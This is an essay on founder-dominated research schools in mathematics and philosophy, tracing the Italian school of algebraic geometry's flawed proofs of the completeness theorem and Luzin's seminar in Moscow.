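# Research schools in mathematics and philosophy built around one dominant teacher

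## What a research school is

A research school is a group of pupils and colleagues who pursue one connected body of research under a leader and meet regularly with the leader and each other. The term became common through studies of nineteenth-century chemistry laboratories, but mathematics and philosophy have had such schools too. In some of them, one teacher, or two or three people, supplied nearly all the problems, the vocabulary and the standards for good work. Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi led such a school in Italian algebraic geometry. Others formed around Nikolai Luzin in Moscow and Alexander Grothendieck near Paris, and in philosophy around Franz Brentano in Vienna, Kazimierz Twardowski in Lwów and Ludwig Wittgenstein at Cambridge.

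A similar pattern has appeared this century in alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The field relies more on argument and mathematics than on experiment. Much of its agenda comes from a few founders, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy.

The usual definition of a research school comes from the historian Gerald Geison, who described "small groups of mature scientists pursuing a reasonably coherent programme of research" alongside advanced students in one institution, in "direct, continuous social and intellectual interaction". Servos (1993) called this definition canonical in *Research Schools and Their Histories*, a review of how historians came to study these groups. Geison's definition excludes people who read the same author but never meet, lecture courses in which students hear finished results,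 and departments whose professors each follow their own interests. A "programme" here is a founder's connected list of problems together with the intended way of solving them.

### What a school needs

Most later studies took their categories from Morrell's *The Chemist Breeders* (1972), which compared the laboratory Justus Liebig opened at Giessen in 1824 with the one Thomas Thomson ran at Glasgow. Morrell first sketched an ideal school. Its director has a programme too large for one person and a strong enough personality to make disciples of the students. Students arrive in steady numbers because they want command of the subject, a qualification or a career. The school can publish its results, ideally in a journal the director controls. A university or some other patron covers the costs. Without such funding, Morrell thought, a once flourishing school could all but die out.

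The most important condition in Morrell's account is technique. A school thrives when it has "relatively simple, fast and reliable" methods that suit a supply of significant problems in a new or growing field. With such methods, ordinary students as well as brilliant ones can finish a piece of research in limited time and publish it. Morrell called the result a knowledge factory.

A director can recruit students, train them and publish their analyses in support of a wrong conclusion, as Thomson did. Between 1819 and 1835 he and his students tried to strengthen the experimental evidence for John Dalton's atomic theory, to find the composition of all known minerals, and to prove William Prout's hypothesis that every element's atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. From 1819 to 1824 the students determined the composition of more than a quarter of the salts that interested Thomson.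 But Prout's hypothesis, as Thomson understood it, is false, because chlorine's atomic weight is about 35.5 times hydrogen's. Morrell's conditions explain how a school grows, but most of them have no bearing on whether its results are true. The exception is reputation, since he noted that hostile criticism from acknowledged leaders in the subject could destroy a director's standing. Such criticism depends on an outside check, meaning any way for someone not trained in the school to find an error in its work or confirm a result.

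### Schools without a laboratory

Mathematicians and philosophers have no laboratory where a teacher can correct students' manual work. Parshall (2004), in *Defining a Mathematical Research School*, considered how to define a research school in mathematics, using algebra at the University of Chicago between 1892 and 1945 as her case. Chicago gives a fair idea of what can replace the laboratory. The university opened in 1892 with graduate teaching as a main purpose, and E. H. Moore, who built up its mathematics department, had students read journal papers, most of them German, present them to the group and try to develop new theorems from them. Reading and presenting were the group's shared work, and Moore influenced students largely through what he steered them towards and how he responded.

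This was a version of the seminar, a regular meeting where members present and criticise work in progress. The form came from the German universities, and Merz (1906), in his history of European thought, traced it back to training schools for priests and teachers. The philological seminars founded at Halle and Göttingen in the eighteenth century were officially meant to prepare schoolmasters, but under classical scholars such as Friedrich August Wolf and Gottfried Hermann, students learned to do research in them. Merz thought the German universities owed their fame to teaching research as well as knowledge. Foreigners went to Germany for this training. In the 1880s, many aspiring American mathematicians went, particularly to study with Felix Klein, before Chicago and a few other universities could train them at home.

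A seminar needs only a room, a leader and enough people who attend regularly, which helps to explain why it suited subjects that require no equipment. It also lets the leader judge a pupil's half-finished work before anyone else has seen it. Pupils learn which questions interest the leader and which bore him. Over time they acquire taste, a sense of which problems deserve effort and what counts as a good answer.

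It is harder to tell who belonged to a school in mathematics than in chemistry, where historians can at least find out who worked in the building. Cantù and Luciano (2021), in *Giuseppe Peano and his School*, quote a definition by José Ferreirós that is close to Geison's: a group normally led by one mathematician, in a single institution, with a significant supply of advanced students. Ferreirós contrasts a school with a mathematical tradition, whose members work in different places but share a research orientation and influence each other in ways historians can trace. A lineage is a related and somewhat narrower idea. It consists of the people who took their problems and vocabulary from the same founder, directly or through pupils, wherever they work, so it can keep growing after the school dissolves.

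The group around Giuseppe Peano, the Turin mathematician known for his axioms of arithmetic, falls awkwardly between these. Luciano (2017), in *Characterizing a Mathematical School*, found that Peano never presented himself as its master, but his collaborators presented him that way and his admirers drew up lists of members. Most of the lists are based on contributions to the *Formulario di Matematica*, an encyclopaedia of mathematics in symbolic notation that Peano published in five editions between 1894 and 1908. The lists include one man with no apparent connection to the group and omit three mathematicians who called themselves Peano's alumni. Pupils' recollections, written for anniversaries and obituaries, are poor evidence of who belonged to a school.

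*Linear groups in Galois fields* (2012) raises a more general objection. A label such as the "Chicago algebraic research school" joins a place to a discipline. The paper treats both as categories that mathematicians used in public speech and that seldom match the groupings in which the mathematics developed. This is a good reason to distrust such names. It is a weaker objection to claims about particular people, such as who attended a seminar or who gave a pupil a dissertation topic, and an argument that a school existed ought to rest on claims of that kind.

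### Sects and apprenticeships

Around 1900 scientists often used "school" as an insult, and Servos collected examples. The English chemist Henry Armstrong complained that the followers of Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, treated "all unbelievers as heretics worthy of the stake" and controlled all the major journals. August Kekulé, who had studied with Liebig and then learned from three other chemists, was pleased to say he no longer belonged to any school.

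Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, developed this suspicion into a theory. In the first edition of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), schools belong to the period before a science matures. They study the same part of nature but disagree about fundamentals, and they disappear once researchers settle on a shared paradigm, an accepted model of what the problems are and how to solve them. Still, in the chapter *The Route to Normal Science*, Kuhn credits the rival optical schools before Newton with much of the material Newton used in his own account, and insists that their members were scientists. By the early 1970s he had conceded that mature sciences have schools too, but he held that they have far fewer than other fields and that competition between them usually ends quickly.

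In *Invisible Colleges* (1972), the sociologist Diana Crane used the word "school" more narrowly, for "the uncritical acceptance on the part of disciples of a leader's idea system". Such a school rejects outside influence and validation, and may found its own journal, which lets it avoid referees from other areas. She compared it to a religious sect that expels members who deviate. She used the term "solidarity group" for much of what Geison would call a research school. In a solidarity group, an influential teacher recruits newcomers, defines the important problems and gives the group a common point of view, but members can still criticise each other's ideas and keep in touch with other groups.

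Crane's two types are better read as conditions that one group can be in at different times, or even at once. Many schools have both orthodox members, who treat the teacher's doctrine as settled and departures from it as disloyalty, and pupils who argue with the teacher and stay. A historian therefore has to ask how many members were orthodox and what they controlled.

Morrell and Crane also disagree about journals. Morrell thinks it is best for the director to have their own journal, while Crane sees such a journal as a sign that the school has closed itself off. I think both are right. A house journal gets ordinary pupils' work into print quickly, partly because it removes the referee who might have stopped a bad paper. How much harm this does depends on whether competent outsiders read the journal anyway.

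Historians' opinion of research schools became more favourable around 1970, with Morrell's article and a handful of other studies. Earlier writers had assumed that schooling and originality conflict. The newer ones, as Servos summarises them, saw no necessary conflict and often argued that a rigorous apprenticeship helps to produce exceptional work. Their main evidence is that eminent scientists have often trained in the laboratories of other eminent scientists. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a famous teacher attracts the ablest applicants and can place them in good posts afterwards, so the pattern would appear even if the teaching added little. It does count against the older claim that schooling reliably dulls the imagination.

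The standard account of what apprentices learn, "tacit knowledge" of the craft, explains little unless someone specifies the knowledge. Servos suspected that historians had replaced the mystery of genius with another mystery. He suggested that technique is only a small part of what masters transmit, and that guidance on the discipline's "problem-structure" and the enthusiasm to persevere are more important. Guidance on problem-structure roughly means showing students which questions are open and where to look for the next one. He added that a book with enough of its author's personality in it, such as Richard Feynman's lectures on physics, might sometimes provide the same things.

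Servos offered this "for what it is worth" and did not test it. If he is right, it fits mathematics and philosophy at least as well as chemistry, because those subjects have so little bench technique to pass on. It also suggests that a school built on one teacher is most vulnerable to errors in that teacher's map of the field. Other people will fail to reproduce results that come from a faulty technique, but a pupil with a faulty map can do years of competent work on questions that lead nowhere, and colleagues trained on the same map will find the work sensible.

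According to the University of Chicago's *Our History*, the mathematics department long appointed its own doctoral graduates to the faculty, and its interests narrowed to a few subjects, including the calculus of variations and projective differential geometry. Saunders Mac Lane, who studied there in that period, judged that the department had trained a few outstanding research mathematicians and produced many "essentially routine theses".

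### Which schools historians see

Historians study schools that left a mark. Lewis (2004), in *The Beginnings of the R. L. Moore School of Topology*, dates the roots of the Texas mathematician's school to around 1900, but its recognition as a school only to the 1930s, by which time Moore and his students were known for their work and in contact with the Polish topologists. If their theorems had interested nobody, there would probably be no article about the school's beginnings. Groups with the same structure but worse luck or worse ideas leave few letters and no commemorative volumes. So even if every famous school had a commanding leader, that would not show that commanding leaders make schools succeed, because the forgotten schools may have had them too.

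The same filter operates inside a school. Only about a fifth of Liebig's students did organic chemistry research that he suggested and directed. Many of the rest went into industry and government, where they promoted his ideas without adding to the school's publications. Servos worried that historians tend to choose schools that make a good story, with ambitious disciples and bitter quarrels. That would make spectacular endings look more typical than they are.

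Three groups did biological research at Yale at overlapping times between 1910 and 1970. Ross Harrison's was a classic research school and those of Grace Pickford and G. Evelyn Hutchinson were not, yet all three produced innovative work over a long period. Three groups at one university are limited evidence, but they show that good research does not require a research school.

### Four questions for each case

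The schools can be compared by asking who set the problems, which words and standards the pupils adopted, who outside each school could find an error, how the school ended, and what survived it.

The question about problems can be answered from dissertation topics, seminar programmes and letters, and the most informative cases are those in which a pupil chose a problem the leader thought unpromising. Vocabulary is harder to judge, because a private language can be both a real advance and a barrier, as Peano's symbols were. Luciano quotes one of Peano's closest collaborators, Cesare Burali-Forti, explaining in 1901 that he had found his results with the help of the symbolism and then written them up in ordinary language so that people who did not know the symbolism could read them. A pupil who can translate in this way keeps the school's work accessible to outsiders.

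A published proof can be checked only by people who know the methods and conventions it relies on, and for a time those people may all be pupils of one teacher. The historian David Rowe, in *Mathematical Schools, Communities, and Networks* (2002), describes the belief that anyone can check a printed proof as the reason histories of mathematics long concentrated on finished theorems and said little about how mathematicians gained and passed on their knowledge. He argues that recent research has undercut this belief. Philosophy has no agreed equivalent of a proof check, so a school's outside critics are usually philosophers from rival traditions, whose objections the school can put down to misunderstanding.

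Morrell had money in mind when he discussed how schools end, but a school can also end when its leader dies, leaves or quarrels with the pupils, or when a government intervenes. A school's work can outlast the group. Cantù and Luciano report that the literature generally treats Peano's school as a firework that went off at the Paris congress of 1900 and then went out, but writers on modern axiomatics still cite the axioms for arithmetic that Peano published in 1889.

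## The Italian school of algebraic geometry under Castelnuovo, Enriques and Severi

The Italian school of algebraic geometry studied the curves and surfaces that polynomial equations define. Its leaders were Guido Castelnuovo (1865–1952), Federigo Enriques (1871–1946) and Francesco Severi (1879–1961). Castelnuovo and Enriques did most of the early work on surfaces together. Severi joined them in the first years of the twentieth century and dominated the school's last phase. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023), in *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, date the school from 1860, when Luigi Cremona obtained Italy's first chair of higher geometry, to Severi's death. They place its peak before the First World War and say its decline began, almost imperceptibly, in the 1920s.

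The leaders were personally close. Godeaux (1971), in *Hommage à Federigo Enriques à l'occasion du centenaire de sa naissance*, writes that Enriques went to Rome for Cremona's courses but worked there under Castelnuovo, who was only about five years older. Castelnuovo married Enriques's sister Elbina in 1896, according to MacTutor's *Abramo Giulio Umberto Federigo Enriques*. Severi had Enriques among his teachers. So the school never had a single master, and its leaders could and did criticize each other's proofs.

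### Curves, surfaces and the classification

An algebraic curve is the set of solutions of a polynomial equation in two unknowns, such as $y^2 = x^3 - x$. The Italians let the unknowns take complex values, which doubles the number of real dimensions, so a curve looks like a sphere with handles, and the number of handles, which can be zero, is its genus. An equation in three unknowns gives an algebraic surface, which has four real dimensions, so nobody can picture it directly.

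To classify surfaces, geometers treat two of them as the same if ratios of polynomials map one onto the other, apart from a few exceptional curves and points. They then look for numbers that these maps do not change. For curves the main one is the genus, which equals the number of independent expressions that can be integrated along the curve without ever becoming infinite. Surfaces turned out to have two candidates, which Mumford (2011) explains for non-specialists in *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest*. In 1868 Alfred Clebsch counted the corresponding expressions on a surface and so defined the geometric genus, $p_g$. Arthur Cayley soon found a related count that was much easier to do, and it led to the arithmetic genus, $p_a$, which is never larger than $p_g$. The two numbers agreed on the first surfaces anyone investigated, and geometers called such surfaces regular. The difference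 $q = p_g - p_a$ is the irregularity.

Attaching a line to each point of a curve of genus one, for example, gives an irregular surface. It has $p_g = 0$ and $p_a = -1$, so $q = p_g - p_a = 1$.

Max Noether, a German founder of the subject, used to say that God created algebraic curves and the Devil algebraic surfaces. *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2022) quotes at length Castelnuovo's later account of how he and Enriques studied surfaces. They constructed many surfaces on paper and sorted them into two imaginary display cases, one for regular surfaces and one for irregular ones. Properties familiar from plane curves held for the regular surfaces but failed in many ways for the irregular ones. The two men guessed at modified properties that might hold for both kinds and tested these guesses on new surfaces they constructed. They looked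 for a logical justification only after a guess had survived these tests. Castelnuovo compared the procedure to experimental science.

In the 1890s Enriques found a surface with $p_g = p_a = 0$ that is not equivalent to a plane, refuting an early guess that no such surface existed. Castelnuovo then proved that the guess holds if the bigenus, a further number of the same family, is also zero. By 1914 Enriques could sort all algebraic surfaces into four broad classes using numbers of this kind, and the school's reputation rests on this classification. Half a century later Kunihiko Kodaira reworked it with much stronger methods and confirmed its main lines.

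### Seeing and proving

The method required people who could tell a promising guess from a bad one, and the leaders relied heavily on that sense. At a congress in 1928, Castelnuovo compared geometric intuition to a "tenuous flame that can guide us in the dark forest". Enriques trusted intuition even more. His student and later collaborator Fabio Conforto recalled a walk on which they discussed a statement that they had failed to prove but that Enriques found evident. When Conforto said he did not see that it was true, Enriques stopped, pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill, and said it was as if Conforto were claiming not to see the dog. They included the statement in their book on rational surfaces, though Conforto thought it perhaps still lacked a satisfactory proof.

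Enriques and Severi had both thought about rigour. Enriques distinguished a small-scale logic, which checks each inference, from a large-scale logic, which grasps how a whole theory fits together, and he complained that teachers gave too much attention to the first. Severi similarly distinguished formal rigour from "substantial" rigour, meaning faithfulness to the geometrical facts. Both had a point, since a reader can verify every line of a proof and still not know why the theorem is true. But a stranger can check small-scale logic from the printed page, while checking large-scale logic requires first learning to see what the author sees. Readers abroad had only the book and could not, as Conforto could, ask Enriques about a doubtful step on a walk.

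In an 1889 paper, Castelnuovo used an unproved principle and said so, arguing that such attempts help science when the author states what he assumes and what he proves. A reader who doubts the principle can then tell which results depend on it.

### What the completeness theorem claims

The theorem that caused the school most trouble concerns how a curve can move on a surface. Suppose a curve $C$ lies on a surface $F$. In the simplest kind of motion, $C$ is the set of points where a ratio of polynomials equals zero, and it changes into another curve as that value runs from zero to infinity. Geometers call two curves joined in this way linearly equivalent, and all the curves equivalent to $C$ make up a linear system. On some surfaces $C$ can also move in ways that no such ratio describes. All the curves it can reach by continuous movement form a continuous system.

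The surface built from lines over the curve $E$ shows the difference between algebraic and linear equivalence. The line over one point of $E$ can slide until it lies over another, so the two lines are algebraically equivalent. They are not linearly equivalent, because that would require a ratio of polynomials on $E$ with a single zero at the first point and a single pole at the second, and $E$ would then be a sphere. The lines form a family with one parameter, which matches the irregularity $q = 1$.

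By the Fundamental Theorem of the subject, this match holds in general. The inequivalent linear systems inside a complete continuous system form a space, the Picard variety, whose dimension is exactly the number of integrals, $q$.

The Italians reached this through a statement about points on $C$. A neighbouring curve $D$ of the continuous system crosses $C$ in $n$ points. As $D$ approaches $C$, these points approach limiting positions, giving one group of $n$ points for each direction in which $C$ can start to move. All these groups are equivalent on $C$. The completeness theorem is the claim that, if $C$ is large enough in a technical sense, every group equivalent to these comes from an actual motion of $C$.

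As Mumford explains, counting dimensions then gives the Fundamental Theorem. Let $N$ be a number that depends on $C$ and $F$. The motions inside the linear system give a family of point groups of dimension $N + p_a - 1$, while the whole class has dimension $N + p_g - 1$. The difference is $p_g - p_a = q$, so if every group comes from an actual motion, $C$ must have $q$ further directions of movement outside the linear system.

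### Enriques's proof of 1904 and its gap

For any given group of points in the class, Enriques tried to construct a curve infinitely close to $C$ that meets $C$ in that group. He added a second curve $B$ that crosses $C$ and treated the two as one curve in two pieces. Among the curves equivalent to this pair that also pass through the crossing points, he could find one that meets $C$ in the required group. If that curve lies infinitely close to the pair, it keeps a double point beside each crossing point, so it must still fall into two pieces, and the piece beside $C$ is the curve he wanted.

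Mumford, who thinks this part is correct, translates it into a line of algebra. Near a crossing, let $C$ be $u = 0$ and $B$ be $v = 0$, so that the pair is $uv = 0$. A nearby curve through the crossing has the equation $uv + t(au + bv) = 0$, where $t$ is tiny. Now

$$(u + tb)(v + ta) = uv + t(au + bv) + t^2ab,$$

so if one treats $t^2$ as zero, the nearby curve splits into two pieces, $u + tb = 0$ and $v + ta = 0$.

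Enriques had thus found a movement of the curve that is valid if $t^2$ is ignored, and he wrongly assumed that any such movement can be continued. For example, $x = t$ solves the equation $x^2 = 0$ if $t^2$ is ignored, but the only exact solution is $x = 0$. Enriques himself gave another example in 1936. Where two surfaces touch along a curve, a path leading sideways off the curve seems at first to stay on both surfaces, but it cannot be continued on both.

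Geometers accepted the proof for about fifteen years. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018), in *Francesco Severi*, note that in 1905 Castelnuovo and Severi independently used the completeness theorem to show that the various definitions of irregularity agree. Severi also published a proof of the Fundamental Theorem that year. In 1921 he pointed out that his proof and Enriques's both relied on the completeness of a system of curves, and that the available algebraic argument for this failed in a class of cases that geometers call special. A member of the school had found the error, but long after other work had come to depend on it.

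### Poincaré and the two truths

By then the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem, in 1910, by analysis (using integrals and limits). He sliced the surface into a family of curves. Each slice has an associated torus (a many-dimensional doughnut) whose points represent classes of point groups on that slice. Poincaré chose a point on every torus so that the choice varied smoothly from slice to slice, and the matching point groups swept out a curve on the surface. The construction has exactly $q$ free constants, which give the $q$ parameters.

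The dispute continued for four more decades because Enriques and Severi thought that a theorem about algebraic curves ought to have an algebraic and geometric proof, and they regarded Poincaré's as borrowed from another subject. Mumford compares them to number theorists who had an analytic proof of the prime number theorem and waited for Atle Selberg to find an elementary one. A mathematician without the school's taste could have considered the matter settled in 1910, but it was reasonable to want an algebraic proof. In *Two Letters by Guido Castelnuovo*, Ciliberto and Fontanari (2022) show that Castelnuovo wrote to Severi and to the younger geometer Beniamino Segre about an algebraic proof of a related equality. Pierre Deligne and Luc Illusie found one in the 1980s.

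Because Poincaré had proved the theorem, no counterexample could expose a faulty geometric proof of it. Only someone willing to check the details could find the error, and proofs in the school's style left out many of those details.

### The quarrel

In the 1930s Enriques returned to the problem with a better idea. If $C_1$ is one infinitely small step away from $C$, adding the difference $C_1 - C$ to $C_1$ should give a second step, then a third, so the movement could continue indefinitely. He admitted in 1936 that he still had to justify doing arithmetic with infinitely close curves.

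Mumford supplied a justification in modern language. If $s$ is the sum of $n$ separate small steps $t_1, \dots, t_n$, each with square zero, then $s^k$ equals $k!$ times the sum of all products of $k$ different steps. Dividing by $k!$ recovers each of those sums from $s$ alone, so the $n$ steps combine into a single motion that is valid up to order $n$. Enriques did not have this argument and offered another, closer to Poincaré's, in which he extended groups of points on each slice of the surface so that they swept out infinitely close curves. Segre apparently objected that the construction might fail on exceptional slices, and Enriques replied in 1938 by asserting that it did not.

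Segre published his own proof in the same year, with a flaw that nobody could repair. In 1942 Enriques and Severi printed rival proofs in the *Commentarii Mathematici Helvetici*, a Swiss journal, and both were wrong. Enriques told Segre in a 1945 letter that Severi's exposition had been "obscure to me and therefore dubious". He wrote that understanding the error in his own proof had also shown him the mistake in Severi's, and that Severi had since discovered a radical error while lecturing on the theory. Enriques now considered his earlier argument with infinitely close curves substantially right, "even if it is not rigorously complete".

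In lecture notes from 1947, Severi announced that he could now prove the theorem algebraically for what he called semiregular curves, 43 years after he had first stated it. His 1958 treatise contains what is probably the same argument. The version there depends on a principle of Segre's that Severi had proved only under an added hypothesis, though he thought it natural to suppose that the principle was always true.

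The algebraic proof came in the 1960s and relied on Alexander Grothendieck's new foundations. Mumford set it out in a short book of 1966, whose preface refers to the "endless and depressing controversy" that had hidden the absence of a proof. The argument, in outline, is that the Picard variety is a group, since one can add classes of curves. Pierre Cartier had proved that for a group of this kind over a field of characteristic zero, like the complex numbers, every first-order deformation extends to an actual family. The dimension of the Picard variety therefore equals the number of independent first-order deformations, which is $q$.

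The condition on the number system is essential. Mathematicians also do geometry over systems of characteristic $p$, where adding 1 to itself $p$ times gives 0. In these systems $p!$ is zero, so we cannot divide by it and the merging of small steps fails. The Fundamental Theorem is false for many surfaces in characteristic $p$, so any correct proof must use something special about characteristic zero. Enriques, who avoided writing equations at all, relied on it without knowing. The school studied only surfaces over the complex numbers, so its members could not easily have noticed this.

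Mumford later read Enriques's papers from the 1930s and generously credited him with "a nearly complete geometric proof" that anticipated Grothendieck's use of higher-order steps. But Mumford already knew the answer, whereas a reader in 1942 could not have known that Enriques's infinitely close curves would one day make sense and that Segre's method would not.

### Severi's other claims

Severi's statements on other subjects fared worse. In 1934 he claimed in effect that finitely many parameters describe all the equivalence classes of groups of a given number of points on a surface, as they do on a curve. In 1968 Mumford proved this false for every surface with $p_g > 0$.

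The refutation uses an expression of the kind that $p_g$ counts, which can be integrated over the surface without becoming infinite. Groups of $n$ points on a surface form a space of dimension $2n$, and adding up the values of the expression at the $n$ points gives a similar expression on that space. Mumford showed that this sum must vanish along any family of equivalent groups. An expression of this type can vanish in at most half of the $2n$ directions, so at least $n$ parameters are needed to distinguish groups that are not equivalent. Since $n$ can be as large as one likes, no finite number of parameters is enough for every $n$.

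In another paper, published in 1946, Severi argued that a surface of degree six can have at most 52 nodes, which are points where the surface looks like the tip of a double cone. In 1996, Wolf Barth constructed a surface of degree six with 65 nodes.

According to Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo, Severi was systematic and methodical in the early years, while Enriques was strongly intuitive. They consider Severi's work careful before the First World War and attribute his later carelessness to an excessive self-confidence that grew after it. Mumford thought that Enriques's intuitions never seemed to fail him, while Severi's extrapolations were sometimes quite wrong. The danger lay more in using intuition to generalise far beyond the examples it came from than in intuition itself. Enriques made the same complaint in his 1945 letter, writing that Severi had sought a more general theorem "instead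 of clarifying the matter in the easiest case".

### Zariski's break

Oscar Zariski, born in what is now Belarus, came to Rome in the early 1920s and took his doctorate under Castelnuovo. He admired all three leaders. He later recalled Castelnuovo telling him more than once that the school's methods had gone as far as they could. In 1927 he moved to the United States, where he agreed to write a survey of the theory of surfaces, published as *Algebraic Surfaces* in 1935.

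Writing *Algebraic Surfaces* forced Oscar Zariski to go through the proofs and set them down for readers who had not learned the subject on walks with Enriques. In his account of the Fundamental Theorem, he lists the proofs of 1904 and 1905, reports that Severi had found neither entirely rigorous, explains exactly where they failed, and credits Poincaré with the first rigorous proof. He later said that finishing the book ended his happiness in the Italian way of doing geometry.

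Zariski learned the abstract algebra that Emmy Noether and Wolfgang Krull had developed in Germany and used it to redefine the basic notions of geometry, instead of repairing the old arguments one at a time. Statements about curves and points became statements about systems of functions, which anyone trained in algebra could check. He then proved the old results again. In the early 1950s, for example, he proved a lemma of Enriques and Severi to modern standards. He and the French mathematician André Weil also worked in characteristic $p$, which would expose any geometric reasoning that tacitly depended on the complex numbers.

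Zariski checked the school's work as an unusually well-informed outsider. He had learned from Castelnuovo which theorems were worth having, so he knew what to rebuild, and his new methods did not depend on the Italians' agreement. His doctoral student Mumford, who published the algebraic proof in 1966 and refuted Severi in 1968, therefore belonged to Castelnuovo's lineage through Zariski.

### How much was rigour to blame?

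The usual explanation of the school's fall is that it lacked rigour. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn cited the school in 1993 as one of their cautionary tales about speculative mathematics. Lack of rigour is a fair description of the proofs, but it is less helpful in explaining why able mathematicians who knew what a complete proof was, and could find each other's mistakes, kept producing faulty proofs for forty years.

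Disputes about whether a proof is correct normally end quickly. When Percy Heawood found a gap in Alfred Kempe's accepted proof of the four-colour theorem, nobody objected for long. De Toffoli and Fontanari describe the Italian quarrel as a series of short disputes like that one, in which the mistake was usually conceded, but the community kept accepting new proofs that later failed. They call a mathematical practice well-functioning when its accepted proofs are reliably rigorous, meaning that a trained reader could in principle fill them in down to the last formal step. By this standard, the Italian school was not well-functioning, at least in some periods.

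This is still an explanation by lack of rigour, but it places the fault in the standard by which colleagues accepted proofs rather than in individual proofs. De Toffoli and Fontanari date the divergence mainly to the 1930s and 1940s. Their own chronology suggests an earlier start, since the 1904 proof was accepted for some fifteen years during the school's best period. The standard was probably loose all along, and did less harm while the leaders worked close to examples they knew thoroughly.

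They also lay much of the blame on Severi, who presented conjectures as theorems. Castelnuovo, by contrast, said openly what he had not proved, and they think Enriques was closer to Castelnuovo. The evidence about Severi is strong. The evidence about Enriques is mixed, because he called his argument with infinitely close curves *pienamente rigorosa* (fully rigorous). His book on surfaces came out in 1949, three years after his death, and the warning that this argument had many gaps came from its editor, Castelnuovo.

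Severi's habits did more harm than anyone else's because of his position. He was the only mathematician in the Accademia d'Italia, and in 1939 he founded the national institute for advanced mathematics and became its president for life. Younger Italians depended on him, and little stopped him from teaching and publishing doubtful results. An orthodoxy like this can survive even when pupils doubt some of its theorems, as long as nobody in a junior post gains by saying which ones are wrong.

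### Decline and persecution

The school's mathematical trouble began before Benito Mussolini came to power in October 1922 and made himself dictator in 1925. The gap in the central theorem was public in 1921. *Guido Castelnuovo's Last Higher Geometry Lectures (1922-23)* (Fontanari 2015) describes the last lectures Castelnuovo gave on the subject, and his doubts about the school's methods, if Zariski remembered them correctly, also date from the 1920s. No law prevented an Italian geometer of 1930 from learning German algebra, but the leaders had little wish to, and their pupils took up the problems the leaders cared about.

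Fascism damaged the school in another way. *From internationalization to autarky*, a study of mathematics in Rome between the wars, describes how the international outlook that Castelnuovo, Enriques, Vito Volterra and Tullio Levi-Civita had promoted gave way completely to a closed, national one, represented above all by Severi. Goodstein and Babbitt (2012), in *A Fresh Look at Francesco Severi*, write of his eagerness to serve the regime, which did lasting damage to his reputation, although he came through several investigations and always denied being antisemitic. National self-sufficiency was a poor policy for algebraic geometry because the subject's new tools were being developed in Göttingen and Paris.

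In the autumn of 1938 the racial laws expelled Jewish professors from Italian universities and academies. Enriques lost his chair in Rome. Castelnuovo had already retired, and during the war he helped organise secret university courses for Jewish students. Beniamino Segre, who had learned geometry in Turin from a distant relative, Corrado Segre, lost his post at Bologna and went to England. Gino Fano left for Switzerland and Alessandro Terracini for Argentina.

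These losses removed several of the people best able to challenge Severi just as he took charge of the new institute. In 1938 Enriques and Segre had both been questioning the weak points of the completeness theorem, and seven years later, with Segre abroad, they were still discussing it by letter. The losses cannot explain the faulty proofs of 1904 and 1905 or the slow decline of the 1920s.

Severi continued to work after the war. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam in 1954, Weil and Pierre Samuel interrupted his lecture with so many objections that he could not finish it. By then geometers abroad were relearning the subject from Zariski's and Weil's foundations, and had to decide result by result which Italian theorems to keep.

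## Luzin's seminar in Moscow, 1914–1936

Nikolai Luzin (1883–1950) led the school that made Moscow a centre of modern mathematics. Its members studied functions of a real variable and sets of points on the line, and in the early years Luzin chose most of their problems. Most of his best pupils left his subject within about ten years, unlike the young geometers in Rome, who depended on Severi and stayed with his questions. In July 1936 several of these Moscow pupils took part in hearings that could have led to Luzin's expulsion from the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

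Luzin owed his start to his teacher, Dmitri Egorov, who arranged a long stay abroad for him. He reached Göttingen at the end of 1910, in low spirits after failing to prove a famous conjecture about the number of points on a line (Demidov, 2021, *Nikolai Nikolaevich Luzin at the crossroads of the dramatic events*). He went on to Paris and joined the circle of Émile Borel, René Baire and Henri Lebesgue, who had worked out how to classify complicated sets and functions, and how to assign a length to sets far more scattered than an interval. He returned home in the summer of 1914, crossing Germany by train just before the fighting began. He published his thesis, *Integral and Trigonometric Series*, in 1915. When he defended it the next April, the university gave him a doctorate without first awarding a master's degree.

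Egorov had a group of students waiting for Luzin, including Dmitri Menshov, Aleksandr Khinchin and Pavel Aleksandrov. The group closely fitted Geison's definition of a research school because it had one leader, was based at one university and was in constant contact. *Nikolay Luzin, his students, adversaries, and defenders* (Neretin, 2017) dates its nickname, Lusitania, to the autumn of 1920 and the following year, but historians use the name for the whole school.

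### Lectures without preparation

Luzin did not prepare his lectures in detail. When he got stuck on a proof at the blackboard, he looked for another route and usually found one in front of the audience. Sometimes he made a mistake on purpose. One former student, whose recollections Neretin reprints, remembered him proving that a square has as many points as one of its sides. Luzin took the decimal digits of a number on the side and assigned them alternately to the two coordinates of a point in the square.

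Then he looked worried and announced that the proof was wrong. Some numbers have two decimal forms, since 0.5 is also 0.4999…, so one has to forbid the second form. But dealing out the digits of 0.14191919… alternately gives 0.111… and 0.4999…, and the second is forbidden. The students were upset that such a small defect had ruined a good proof and began suggesting repairs, which Luzin criticised one by one. (One repair that works is to deal out blocks of digits, keeping every run of 9s together with the digit after it.) The student thought Luzin wanted them to remember the simple idea and to see how much work it takes to turn an idea into a proof.

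Luzin supervised research at his flat in the Arbat district, where each pupil had a fixed evening once a week. Andrei Kolmogorov, who shared his evening with Pyotr Novikov, recalled that the main rule was to try to prove a conjecture, try to build a counterexample when the proof stalled, and then go back to the proof. Pupils could not leave the area until they had a result. Kolmogorov thought this explained why the school became so good at constructing counterexamples.

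Luzin also wanted pupils to start research early, before reading the thick monographs. Another pupil, Mikhail Lavrentiev, remembered his advice to learn 20 or 30 per cent of distant examination subjects, such as astronomy, and steer the examiner towards that part. By an unwritten rule, a postgraduate who had his own result on an examination topic answered questions only about that result. So the pupils preferred inventing a new version of a problem to reading 300 pages in a foreign language. Lazar Lyusternik, another member of the group, believed that Lusitania broke up so quickly because of this early independence, which pupils soon showed in other fields too.

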